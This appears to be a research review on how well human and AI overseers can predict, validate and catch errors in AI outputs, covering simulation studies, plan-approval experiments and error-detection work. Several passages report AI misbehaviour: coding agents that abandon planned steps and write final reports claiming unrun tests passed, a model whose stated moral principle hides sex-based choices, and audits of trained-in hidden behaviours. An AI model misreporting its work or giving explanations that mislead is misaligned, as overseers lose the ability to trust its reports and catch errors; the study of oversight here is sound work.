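Two language models did the same task as judges, and their gains look far larger than people's. Explanations raised average accuracy by about 30 points for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, and by about 15 points for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. Much of the difference in gains comes from the scoring, because judges could answer that they were unable to guess, which counted as wrong, while people always had to choose yes or no.

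For one set of questions, the weaker judge guessed 44% of the time without GPT-4's reasoning and 77% of the time with it. Its overall accuracy rose from 36% to 66%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 81% to 85%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it did not guess, its accuracy would have been about 64% without the reasoning and 77% with it, a gain of 14 points rather than 30. The stronger judge's gain on the same questions would shrink from about 20 points to 10.

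By this calculation, the judges still gained more than people did, but by much less than the headline figures suggest. Those figures also need some caution, because a few rows of the published results show more correct answers than guesses, which is impossible under the stated scoring. The judges were also poor stand-ins for individual people, giving the same prediction as a participant only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

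### How much of the gain is about the AI

Hong and Roth's second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), had no human predictors. It compared two families of explanation. *Self-generated rationales* are a model's own account of its answer, written either as reasoning before the answer or as a justification after it. *Verbalized feature attributions* use a separate method to calculate which parts of a text most influenced the answer, then put the result into words, for example by quoting the most influential sentence.

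Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. For each of 1,204 original questions, the researchers randomly picked another question about the same passage. GPT-5-mini, the judge, predicted the model's answer to the second question, first without an explanation and then with one. The table gives the range of accuracy gains across the three models, counting a prediction as correct only if it exactly matched the model's answer.

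| What the judge saw about the original answer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence, quoted | 10 to 17 |
| That sentence plus its most influential word | 8 to 9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The influential evidence, rephrased by a language model | About 2 |
| The most influential word alone | −1 to +1 |

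The advantage of reasoning traces persisted when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the judge for one of the models, with a gain of 18 points instead of 24. The gain from quoting a sentence fell from 17 points to 4. In the January study, however, reasoning written before the answer helped the judges no more than a justification written after it.

The June gains may not reflect much understanding of the model. The "changed" question was a different question about the same passage, so any explanation that revealed more of the passage could still leak information that helped the judge answer it. According to the paper's description of the method, the judge receives the passage, but the printed prompts contain only the questions, the first answer and the explanation. In one published example, the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning trace already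 includes the statement that the passage doesn't mention such an office. The model responded that the question had no answer, which the judge could read directly from the trace.

Hong and Roth checked how much of the gain was specific to one model by giving the judge reasoning from a different model. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18 points. About three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the task rather than about Llama.

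Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found something similar with stronger models and better-controlled changes. They took real records, such as patients' test results or employees' profiles, and asked 18 language models for a yes/no judgment and an explanation. For the changed case, they used another real record that differed in at most two features. This avoids the unnatural cases, such as medically inconsistent patients, that can arise when a language model invents the changes. Five language models, most also among the 18, made the predictions.

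To compare models that were not equally easy to predict, the researchers divided each simulation gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 points, which was 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. The same formula gives about 5% for the human participants in the January study, though the tasks were too different for a close comparison.

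Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell from 36% to 32% for OpenAI's GPT-5 family and by 2 to 3 points for the other families. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack, but the unrelated model's explanations still produced most of the gain. Studies testing whether an explanation reveals how a particular AI works should therefore compare it with another AI's explanation as well as with no explanation.

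The kind of change also matters when researchers use predictability as a training goal. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded language models for reasoning that helped another model predict their answers to changed questions. Some changes removed a planted cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, and others were ordinary variations on the question. To stop the predictor from answering the questions itself, they selected variations on which the two models disagreed about the right answer. Training improved a score for detecting the influence of cues by 35 points, but raised accuracy on the ordinary variations by only 2.

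### Which reasoning step mattered

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which steps in a reasoning trace led to a later one. Eighty native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 questions about how two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had solved primary-school maths problems. Each question highlighted a target sentence and four earlier sentences in the reasoning, and asked which of the four would change the target sentence if removed. As a hint, participants saw how the changed sentence would begin.

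The researchers found the correct answers by experiment:

1. They split the model's reasoning into sentences and picked a target.
2. They deleted one earlier sentence, kept all the others, and had the model write the target sentence again. The model always chose its most probable next word, so chance could not alter the result.
3. Another language model rated how similar the new sentence was to the original. A very low rating meant that the deleted sentence had influenced the target, and a very high one meant that it had not. The researchers discarded borderline cases.
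4. They repeated this for other earlier sentences, then built questions with one influential sentence and three that made no difference.

Participants chose the influential sentence 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and the best score was 48%. Neither a technical background nor more time on a question was associated with better results. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the most common answer was right 42% of the time according to the paper's abstract and 40% according to its results section. If the correct figure is 40% (10 of 25), random guessing would do at least that well about 7% of the time. Participants did much better on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (38%) than on Qwen-3's (21%).

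An example shows why the task is so hard. A problem states that James runs 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence in the model's reasoning repeats that distance. Deleting the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" led the model to write something else instead. Most readers would probably pick the earlier sentence that gives the distance, but deleting that one has little effect because the figure is still in the problem.

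Levy and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't take reasoning traces at face value as accounts of how a model works. Their results support this for the influence of individual sentences, but whether reading a trace helps people judge an answer is a separate question. The results are weaker evidence about oversight because a sentence can change the wording of the next step without changing the final answer. The models had also solved every problem correctly, so there were no wrong answers to catch. A reader who looks for the facts that support a step is asking whether the step is justified, which is often what a checker needs to know, even if those facts didn't prompt the model to write it.

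### Foreseeing failures in new situations

The argument for counterfactual prediction as a proxy is that overseers have to deal with cases they haven't seen. Suppose a loan officer learns that the AI wrongly rejected a nurse because of her irregular pay. If she can tell that it will also reject seasonal workers and freelancers, she knows which files to check first. A manager who knew this could stop using the AI for those applications. Forward simulation can also test this ability if it uses new cases, but a controlled change to a case shows more precisely which feature a person thinks the AI relies on.

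The task can also reveal explanations that would mislead an overseer. Mayne and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who relied on the stated principle would have predicted the wrong choice, and might have missed that the model treated men and women differently. Across the models with a reported rate, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

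The gap in this argument is that someone can predict a recommendation without being able to judge it. Person B, who can't tell right answers from wrong ones, would predict the result of every edit but not know which rejections were mistakes. Counterfactual prediction is useful to the officer in the example because she already knows that irregular pay is a poor reason to reject a nurse. The proxy is therefore more likely to predict successful oversight among people who know the subject well, but most of the studies here used general-knowledge questions or had no human participants.

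An overseer may not need to predict the result of a change, either. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, point out that anyone with access to a model can run the changed case. A loan officer who can edit and resubmit an application will learn the result more reliably than by predicting it. She still has to think of an edit worth trying, but the usual test supplies the edit and so doesn't measure that skill. Karvonen and colleagues defend the test as a way to check explanation tools on questions with known answers before relying on the tools for questions whose answers can't be checked, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested.

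Their own results come closest here to comparing this proxy with an oversight task, although AI agents rather than people made the predictions. In one case, the model Gemma misread a short program whose inputs were named "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" cut the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1. The agents had to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. Three kinds of tool that read a model's internal activity did not measurably improve their predictions.

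The same kinds of tools had clearly helped in earlier *auditing games*, where an agent has to uncover a hidden behaviour that researchers have trained into a model. A developer who screened tools by counterfactual prediction would have rejected ones that were useful for auditing. But the auditing games may have been the less realistic test. Trained-in quirks tend to show up in the model's internal activity as ideas unrelated to the prompt, which makes them easy to spot. Naturally occurring errors usually depend on something in the prompt, and the tools rarely indicated which feature of the prompt caused which behaviour.

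None of these studies followed participants from counterfactual prediction into an oversight job, and such studies seem rare, if any exist. Chen, Zhong and colleagues left the effect on practical uses such as debugging to future work. Researchers could test the argument about foresight directly by having loan officers predict the AI's recommendations on edited applications, then giving them a day's files and enough time to check only a quarter. If the proxy works, explanations that improve the officers' predictions should also lead them to check more of the files the AI got wrong.

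## Plan validation before an AI acts

A loan officer who can predict an AI's errors knows which files to check. If the AI draws up a plan and waits for approval, she can also stop a mistake before it affects anyone. This matters most for AI *agents*, systems that carry out a task through a series of actions such as editing files or booking flights, because some of those actions are hard to undo. But plan approval prevents harm only if reviewers can tell bad plans from good ones and the agent then follows the approved plan.

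### Judging rules for a robot team

Two experiments at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested how well people can judge plans written as *formal specifications*, which are rules in mathematical logic that limit what a robot may do. A computer can often prove that a robot obeys such rules, but it takes human judgment to tell whether the rules achieve what people want. Engineers often claim that formal specifications are easy for people to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about one family of specifications, and none had tested it on people.

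The experiments used signal temporal logic, which adds time windows to ordinary logic. It has two main operators:

- G[a,b](φ), "always", means that φ is true at every moment from a to b.
- F[a,b](φ), "eventually", means that φ is true at one or more moments from a to b.

Real rules get complicated quickly. Put into words, one that Siu and colleagues quote from earlier research requires that either z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491 and v stays at 3.31 or more from time 473 to 490, or z does not stay below 1.69 and y is below 10.54 at some moment from time 473 to 491.

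In the 2023 experiment, 62 people judged rules for a team playing capture-the-flag on a grid. To win, the blue team had to avoid the red players, who never moved, reach a flag and bring it home. Participants saw a starting map and a specification, and chose one of three answers:

- Valid: every plan that obeys the rules wins.
- Invalid, because no plan can obey the rules.
- Invalid, because some plans that obey the rules lose.

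An invented example shows how a specification can look right and still be invalid. Suppose a blue robot must always keep away from red players, eventually stand on the flag's square, and eventually be in its home area. These rules seem to describe winning, but a robot that starts at home has already met the last one, so it can walk to the flag and never return.

Each participant judged 30 specifications and was right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have averaged 50%. Someone guessing at random among the three answers would have averaged 33%. Having three answers also makes the test stricter than oversight requires, because a participant who rejected a bad specification for the wrong reason was marked wrong but would still have stopped it.

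Participants erred towards approval. They were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but wrong more often than right about specifications that allowed the blue team to lose, by a large margin in both cases. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. But a specification is valid only if every plan it allows wins, so the reviewer has to look for a plan that loses.

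Difficulty with the notation doesn't seem to explain the result. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants were only 0.09 standard deviations more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. People more familiar with formal methods scored a little higher, with a rank correlation of 0.28. The 13 participants who rated themselves familiar were very confident, but no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. An organisation that put such experts in charge of approving plans would get somewhat better judgments, but it couldn't use their confidence to decide which judgments to double-check.

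### Making people look for examples

If people approve a specification after imagining one winning plan, requiring them to work through more plans might help. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tried this with a simpler game. A blue robot had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Fifty-five people each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50%.

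The control group only read the specifications. The other two groups used *active learning*, a teaching method in which students do something with the material instead of just studying it. They had to draw three winning routes that obeyed the rules before answering "valid", or one losing route that obeyed the rules before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, software checked whether each route obeyed the rules.

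| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing routes, with software checks | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than chance, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent. Each group had only 13 to 15 people after Hurley and colleagues excluded eight who had given up. Based on the reported averages and spreads, drawing routes with software checks could have changed accuracy by between about −6 and +16 points, so a useful benefit remains possible.

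Scores were higher than in 2023, but this experiment used a different game and offered two answers instead of three, so the increase doesn't show that people had become better at the task. Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy, as it didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any of the three groups.

The routes participants drew help explain why drawing them helped so little. In the group without software checks, 34% of the routes broke the rules. Participants who drew routes that obeyed the rules were more likely to judge valid specifications correctly, but also more likely to judge invalid ones wrongly. In the invalid cases, they had presumably found three winning routes and concluded that all routes would win. So people could understand the rules well enough to apply them and still approve an invalid specification.

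One participant used a better method, imagining a robot that wanted to be caught and checking whether the rules would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training reviewers to look for such cases, or having software find and show them. They also wonder whether lawyers or forensic accountants, who look for loopholes professionally, would do better than experts in logic.

Both experiments measured only how well people validated plans. No robot acted on a participant's verdict, so the results don't show whether doing well on this proxy task predicts successful oversight. The task was also unusually demanding, since each specification allowed many routes. An AI agent's plan is usually a short list of steps in ordinary language, which may be easier to check. But a step such as "select a suitable flight" also leaves the agent many ways to comply, some of them bad.

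### From a plan to its result

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) examined plans and the results of carrying them out. In the study, 248 online workers used an AI agent for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model far weaker than current ones. It first wrote a plan as a numbered list, then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer.

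The experiment independently varied how involved participants were in planning and in execution, which made four groups. In planning, participants either accepted the agent's plan as it was or could edit it. In execution, the agent either acted automatically or showed each action first, so that the participant could approve it, comment on it or replace it. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the plan covered every requirement and all the necessary details.

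The table covers the 127 participants who could not edit plans, so that everyone was judging the same six plans. The trust figures are derived from the published scores.

| Task | Plan rating | Trusted the plan | Correct result, automatic execution | Correct result, user could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card | 3 | 84% | 78% | 72% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 94% | 44% | 42% |
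| Set alarms | 5 | 95% | 95% | 89% |
| Book flights | 5 | 86% | 98% | 91% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 23% |

On average, 87% of participants trusted the three perfect plans, and the same share trusted the three flawed ones. If distrust counts as rejection, participants rejected flawed plans (hits) and perfect plans (false alarms) at the same 13% rate, so d' was zero. Across all four groups, the correlation between trust in a plan and its quality was 0.056.

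He and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.72 between plan quality and "calibrated trust", which means trusting perfect plans and distrusting all others. Users who trusted every plan would get full marks on the perfect plans and none on the flawed ones. They would therefore also produce a high correlation, so the result is not evidence of good judgment.

Some of the trust in flawed plans was reasonable, because people were asked whether carrying out the plan could produce a correct result, and the flawed credit card plan usually did. But people also trusted the currency plan, which never worked without editing, almost as much as the flight plan, which nearly always worked.

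### The value of a good plan and the value of checking it

Plan quality greatly affected execution, which succeeded in 1.8% of cases when the plan was poor (rated 1 or 2), 59% when it was rated 3 or 4, and 66.7% when it was perfect. These differences are partly due to the tasks themselves, since most of the poor plans were for the currency exchange. The figure for perfect plans also combines two tasks that usually succeeded with one that usually failed. Still, a better plan would clearly have helped with the currency exchange, because the existing one had a flaw that made success impossible.

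Having people check plans improves results only if they recognise the bad plans and change them for the better. The experiment measured the effect of editing by comparing participants who could edit plans with those who couldn't. When plans were executed automatically, the overall success rate was 47% with editing and 54% without. When participants could intervene during execution, it was 56% with editing and 53% without. Neither difference was significant.

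These averages combine benefits on one task with harm on others. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The agent's plan put both transactions under one main step, and because the agent turned each main step into a single action, it made only the first transaction. Splitting the step in two would have fixed the problem. Plan editing raised the success rate from zero to 10% with automatic execution and to 13% when users could intervene.

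A participant who knew all about currency exchange could still approve this plan, since it included both transactions. To see the flaw, she had to remember from the tutorial how the agent converted steps into actions. Person A, who knows the right answers but nothing about the AI, would fail as an overseer here.

Editing also made good plans worse. The average ratings of the three perfect plans fell from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Judging by the published counts, participants seem to have spoiled roughly one perfect plan in ten, but severely enough to lower the average. In the alarm task with automatic execution, the success rate fell from 95% to 75%. He and colleagues excluded four people who each produced more than three low-quality plans, so editing probably did slightly more damage in the full sample.

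As agents get better at planning, reviewers like these will find fewer flaws to fix, and their edits will be more likely to make a good plan worse. Limiting reviewers to approving or rejecting plans would prevent bad edits, but it would depend entirely on their ability to tell good plans from bad, and participants could barely do this. However, participants had little at stake, with a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan or correct result. People spending their own money might read more carefully.

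The study comes close to testing the predictive validity of plan validation, because the same people judged plans and produced results. But the published analysis doesn't report whether the participants who judged plans best also achieved the best results. It shows that judgments were poor on average and that opportunities to edit had mixed effects, but not whether a plan-validation test could identify the better overseers.

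### A perfect plan that usually failed

The trip to Japan shows a problem that even an ideal plan reviewer could not have solved. The user asked for a week that included Mount Fuji, several other sights, and the deer park in Nara on 4 October, with hotels under 10,000 yen a night. The agent planned to generate itineraries, show them to the user, ask her to choose one, and book the hotels. He et al. gave this plan the top rating.

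With automatic execution, the agent chose the itinerary itself. It usually picked the first one, although only the second matched the request, and then booked hotels for the wrong trip. Just 6% of attempts succeeded, compared with 23% when participants could intervene during execution, a significant improvement. Editing the plan didn't help, with success rates of 3% under automatic execution and 22% when participants could intervene.

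A reviewer could not have found the error in the plan, because the itineraries did not exist yet. She could have noticed that the plan depended on a choice and asked to approve that choice, but the plan already included this approval step and the agent skipped it. More than three quarters of the participants who could check each action still ended up with the wrong trip.

Good plans led to bad results in other tasks too. Of 717 cases with a perfect plan, 235 failed. In about half of the failures, the agent chose the right actions but got a detail wrong, such as which itinerary to book. In nearly all of the rest, it failed to produce a usable action. Current agents probably fail to produce a usable action much less often. Errors in details seem more likely to persist, because many details only become known once the work has begun.

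### Approving plans from current agents

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the code, writes a plan for the changes, and waits for the developer's approval before editing anything. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *WAYPOINT* to find out how developers use such plans.

Six participants described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them, or approving them with little or no review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Another said they would have saved 30 minutes by reading a section they had skipped.

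Careful readers could also miss flaws. One interviewee described an agent that proposed a connection between systems that a network restriction made impossible, but the restriction was recorded deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only in someone's head. Effective oversight requires errors to be detectable, and no reviewer, however skilled, could detect such errors from the plan alone.

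However, people who review plans carelessly may still oversee the work carefully. One developer spent less than five minutes on a plan but then inspected the resulting code line by line. Some could reverse the changes, so they accepted plans they didn't understand. These people would score poorly on a test of plan validation, even though they may catch most errors later. Another person hardly reviewed the finished code because they had already seen the plan, so a mistake in the plan could have serious consequences. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers' habits, similarly found that developers who watched an agent's output and interrupted when necessary reviewed its approval requests less closely.

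High approval rates are hard to interpret. Felder and colleagues cite a coding system whose users approved 82% of the plans it generated. If 82% of the plans were good, that rate could reflect excellent judgment, but users could also have approved plans without reading them.

Felder and colleagues then built an interface, Waypoint, to make plans easier to review. It separates assumptions that the agent has checked against the code from those it hasn't, highlights important decisions, and adds tests that the finished work must pass. Sixteen people with professional software experience each used Waypoint to plan one new feature for a bookmark manager and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex to plan another.

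With Waypoint, more of the changes participants requested were about the software's behavior and how to verify it, and fewer were about the plan's presentation. Participants reported feeling more in control and more ready to accept the work, but they spent longer on review. Participants in He and colleagues' study were also ready to trust plans, including bad ones, so an interface that increases acceptance is an improvement only if the accepted plans are good.

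Felder and colleagues also had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans and checked whether the agents had implemented what participants asked for. Few other studies connect plan review to finished work from current agents. But this check mainly tests whether agents keep to a plan. To test the reviewers' judgment, researchers could plant flaws in some plans and compare how often people using each interface accept plans that still contain them.

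### What agents do after stating a plan

Several interviewees distinguished agreeing with a plan from trusting the agent to carry it out. One had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave some of them out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured such gaps by comparing what agents said they would do, what the software logs showed they did, and what they reported afterwards. The data came from a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions by real developers.

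They sorted every step into one of six types, such as reading, writing or running a command, and defined how far an agent departed from its plan as

divergence = 1 − (longest sequence of planned steps that also occurs, in order, in the log / number of planned steps)

Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit it and run the tests, but the log shows only reading and editing. Two of the three planned steps occur in order, so the divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, the average divergence was 0.36. Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps.

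These figures are a rough guide to what happens after a person approves a plan. Many of the "plans" were passing remarks about what the agent would do next, which developers had not necessarily approved. The researchers used a language model to find planned steps, and when they checked a sample by hand, about a fifth of the steps it listed were not in the text. These errors would make agents seem to abandon more steps than they did. But the six types are so broad that an agent could edit the wrong file and still appear to follow its plan.

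Departing from a plan isn't always bad, because an agent may discover halfway through that the plan won't work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that divergence from the plan did not predict whether developers later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). Developers may have overlooked some errors, so later corrections are an imperfect measure of quality. Still, the result doesn't support relying only on whether an agent kept to its plan to detect bad work.

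After approving a plan, a developer often reads the agent's final report to learn what happened. On average, these reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. Some also claimed results that the log didn't support, such as "All tests pass" in a session where the agent had searched the test files but never run them.

The further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plan rather than the log (rank correlation 0.55). Part of this correlation results from how the two quantities were measured. If every planned step occurs in the log in the same order, a report can't match the plan better than it matches the log, so sessions with no divergence can't show drift towards the plan. But in the sessions with the most divergence, where a report could have matched either one better, reports typically matched the abandoned plan better. A developer who approved a plan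 and then read only the report could easily conclude that the agent had followed the plan.

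## Error detection on single answers and models

A developer who has approved a plan and read the agent's report still has to decide whether the work is right. Error detection tests this judgment directly. Person A, who knows the right answers, would do better at it than Person B, who knows only the AI, which isn't true of the prediction tasks. Person A would also do better at real oversight, which is the main reason to consider error detection the closest proxy.

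Error detection tasks still differ from real oversight. Researchers make errors common, often putting them in half of all cases, because they would need many more cases to measure detection if errors were rare. Participants also know to look for errors and have no other work to distract them.

The wording of a warning can affect how many errors people catch. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified pictures of dark and light cells with help from an AI that gave wrong advice on one kind of picture. In the first phase, people told that the AI was "20% wrong" misclassified 13% of those pictures. People given the same information as "80% correct" misclassified 20%, and people told nothing misclassified 29%.

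Noticing an error may not change a decision, either. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. Yet they revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). The catch rate is therefore a poor guide to the final ratings. This isn't necessarily a failure, since an expert whose rating was already correct should keep it when the AI is wrong.

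### Judging answers to hard science problems

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people recognise wrong answers that they can't check for themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering institutes. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. The language model DeepSeek R1 had answered every problem, and four of the eight answers each participant saw were wrong. Participants earned $0.25 for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

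Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the AI's answer. Each of the other four also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards.

The published accuracy and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted) are enough to work out how many wrong answers people caught. Half the answers were wrong, so accuracy is the average of the two shares:

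wrong answers caught = 2 × accuracy − right answers accepted

For the reasoning trace, this gives 2 × 60.4% − 76.0% = 44.8%. The last three columns of the table contain calculations of this kind, which use pooled figures and treat each group as a single reviewer.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Sensitivity (d') | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
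| Answer only | 53.8% | 60.9% | 47% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 45% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 64.6% | 48% | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Argument for the answer | 58.3% | 75.0% | 42% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 53% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

Palod and colleagues also report the share of wrong answers accepted, which implies catch rates within about a point of these.

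People were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones whether they saw the reasoning trace or the two-sided arguments. The main difference was in response bias. People who saw the trace were more inclined to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

People who saw a reasoning trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, but only about 2 points more of the wrong ones. If the trace had been merely persuasive, it should have led people to accept many more wrong answers too. Palod and colleagues nevertheless call reasoning traces "persuasive but not informative" and conclude that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

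The paper's conclusion relies on a stricter criterion, that an aid should lead people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones. An aid can improve sensitivity and still fail this test if it also makes people more willing to accept answers. But by the paper's own rates, summaries passed too, not just the two-sided arguments. People with summaries accepted 66% of right answers, against 60% for those with the answer alone, and rejected 49% of wrong ones, against 46%.

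The study is too small to show whether the trace or the two-sided arguments helped people more in telling right answers from wrong ones. Each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so the difference in d' between the two has a margin of error of about ±0.5. Even the improvement over the answer alone could be due to chance, as could the difference in response bias. The margins of error would be somewhat wider if the calculation accounted for each person having judged several answers.

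If the rates are roughly right, which aid is better depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose people judged 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and behaved as they did in the study. With two-sided arguments they would catch about 27 errors and reject 307 right answers, compared with about 22 and 228 with the trace. The two-sided arguments would be better only if missing an error were more than about 19 times as bad as rejecting a right answer. If the two mistakes were equally bad, both groups would do far worse than someone who accepted every answer.

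Traces may also shift different reviewers' judgments in different directions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, where the overseers were language models, longer traces did not reduce their detection of planted errors but raised the share of correct work they rejected by 21 percentage points.

People's opinions of the explanations were again a poor guide to how well the explanations helped them judge answers. They most often said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer (83% of responses), but their catch rate was lowest with it. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they didn't. A confusing trace may have been a useful sign that the AI was wrong.

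The ranking of the aids also depended on what people knew. When participants said they knew the solution immediately, they judged 80% of answers correctly with the answer alone, 64% with a trace and 62% with two-sided arguments. When they said they might solve the problem given more time, they judged 47%, 62% and 64% correctly, respectively. These subgroups are small, and people may have overestimated their knowledge. Still, an employer with expert reviewers has little reason to choose an interface based on how well it worked for people who couldn't solve the problems.

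### Sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) let participants check some of an AI's answers against sources, whereas participants in the science study had only the explanation and what they already knew. In the 2025 study, 308 online workers answered eight factual questions with help from an invented AI called Theta. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. Half of the answers were wrong, but the researchers didn't tell participants this or give them any feedback. Participants answered the questions themselves rather than grading Theta, which makes the task closer to a real decision than the one in the science study.

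| What came with Theta's answer | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Sources | 73% | 32% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. The same pooled calculation as before gives a d' of about −0.3 with neither, −0.2 with explanations and +0.2 with sources. So explanations mostly shifted response bias, while sources improved sensitivity.

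The negative values mean people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so Theta's wrong answers tended to match what people already believed. The study is therefore a hard test of overreliance, but its catch rates would poorly predict how often people catch errors on ordinary questions.

Of the 308 people, 189 didn't open a single link. When people did open one, they corrected 37% of Theta's wrong answers, compared with 24% when they had links but didn't open them. But more careful people may simply be more likely to click. The links also led mostly to accurate, relevant pages, which a real AI system can't guarantee.

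Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One answer stated that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People still accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were contradictory, so differences between the questions might account for some of the gap.

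### Finding a faulty model

Earlier studies tested whether people could use explanations to tell that a whole model was faulty. A model can be right on most test cases for a bad reason, such as recognising a hospital's tag on an X-ray instead of the disease, and then fail at another hospital. Someone who checks single answers may see nothing wrong. The studies used image classifiers that predate the spread of chatbots, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but no later work covered here has tested this version of the proxy as directly.

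Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, a model's predictions and heat maps of what had influenced those predictions, then rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend selling the model. With three kinds of heat map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background of the picture. A model trained on wrong labels got 1, 2 and 1, but participants mostly gave its predictions, not the heat maps, as their reason.

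In a separate computer analysis, heat maps did highlight the background when a model relied on it. Most testers also said that the background model's heat maps had not highlighted what they expected, but some of them still recommended selling the model. Testers had seen the warning sign without reaching a firm verdict, much as experts in *EduPanel* noticed errors without changing their ratings.

These testers had a reason to look at the background because the heat maps highlighted it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when people don't know what to look for. They told only some of their 200 participants that the model might rely on an irrelevant cue. The table gives the median recommendation on the same five-point scale.

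| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

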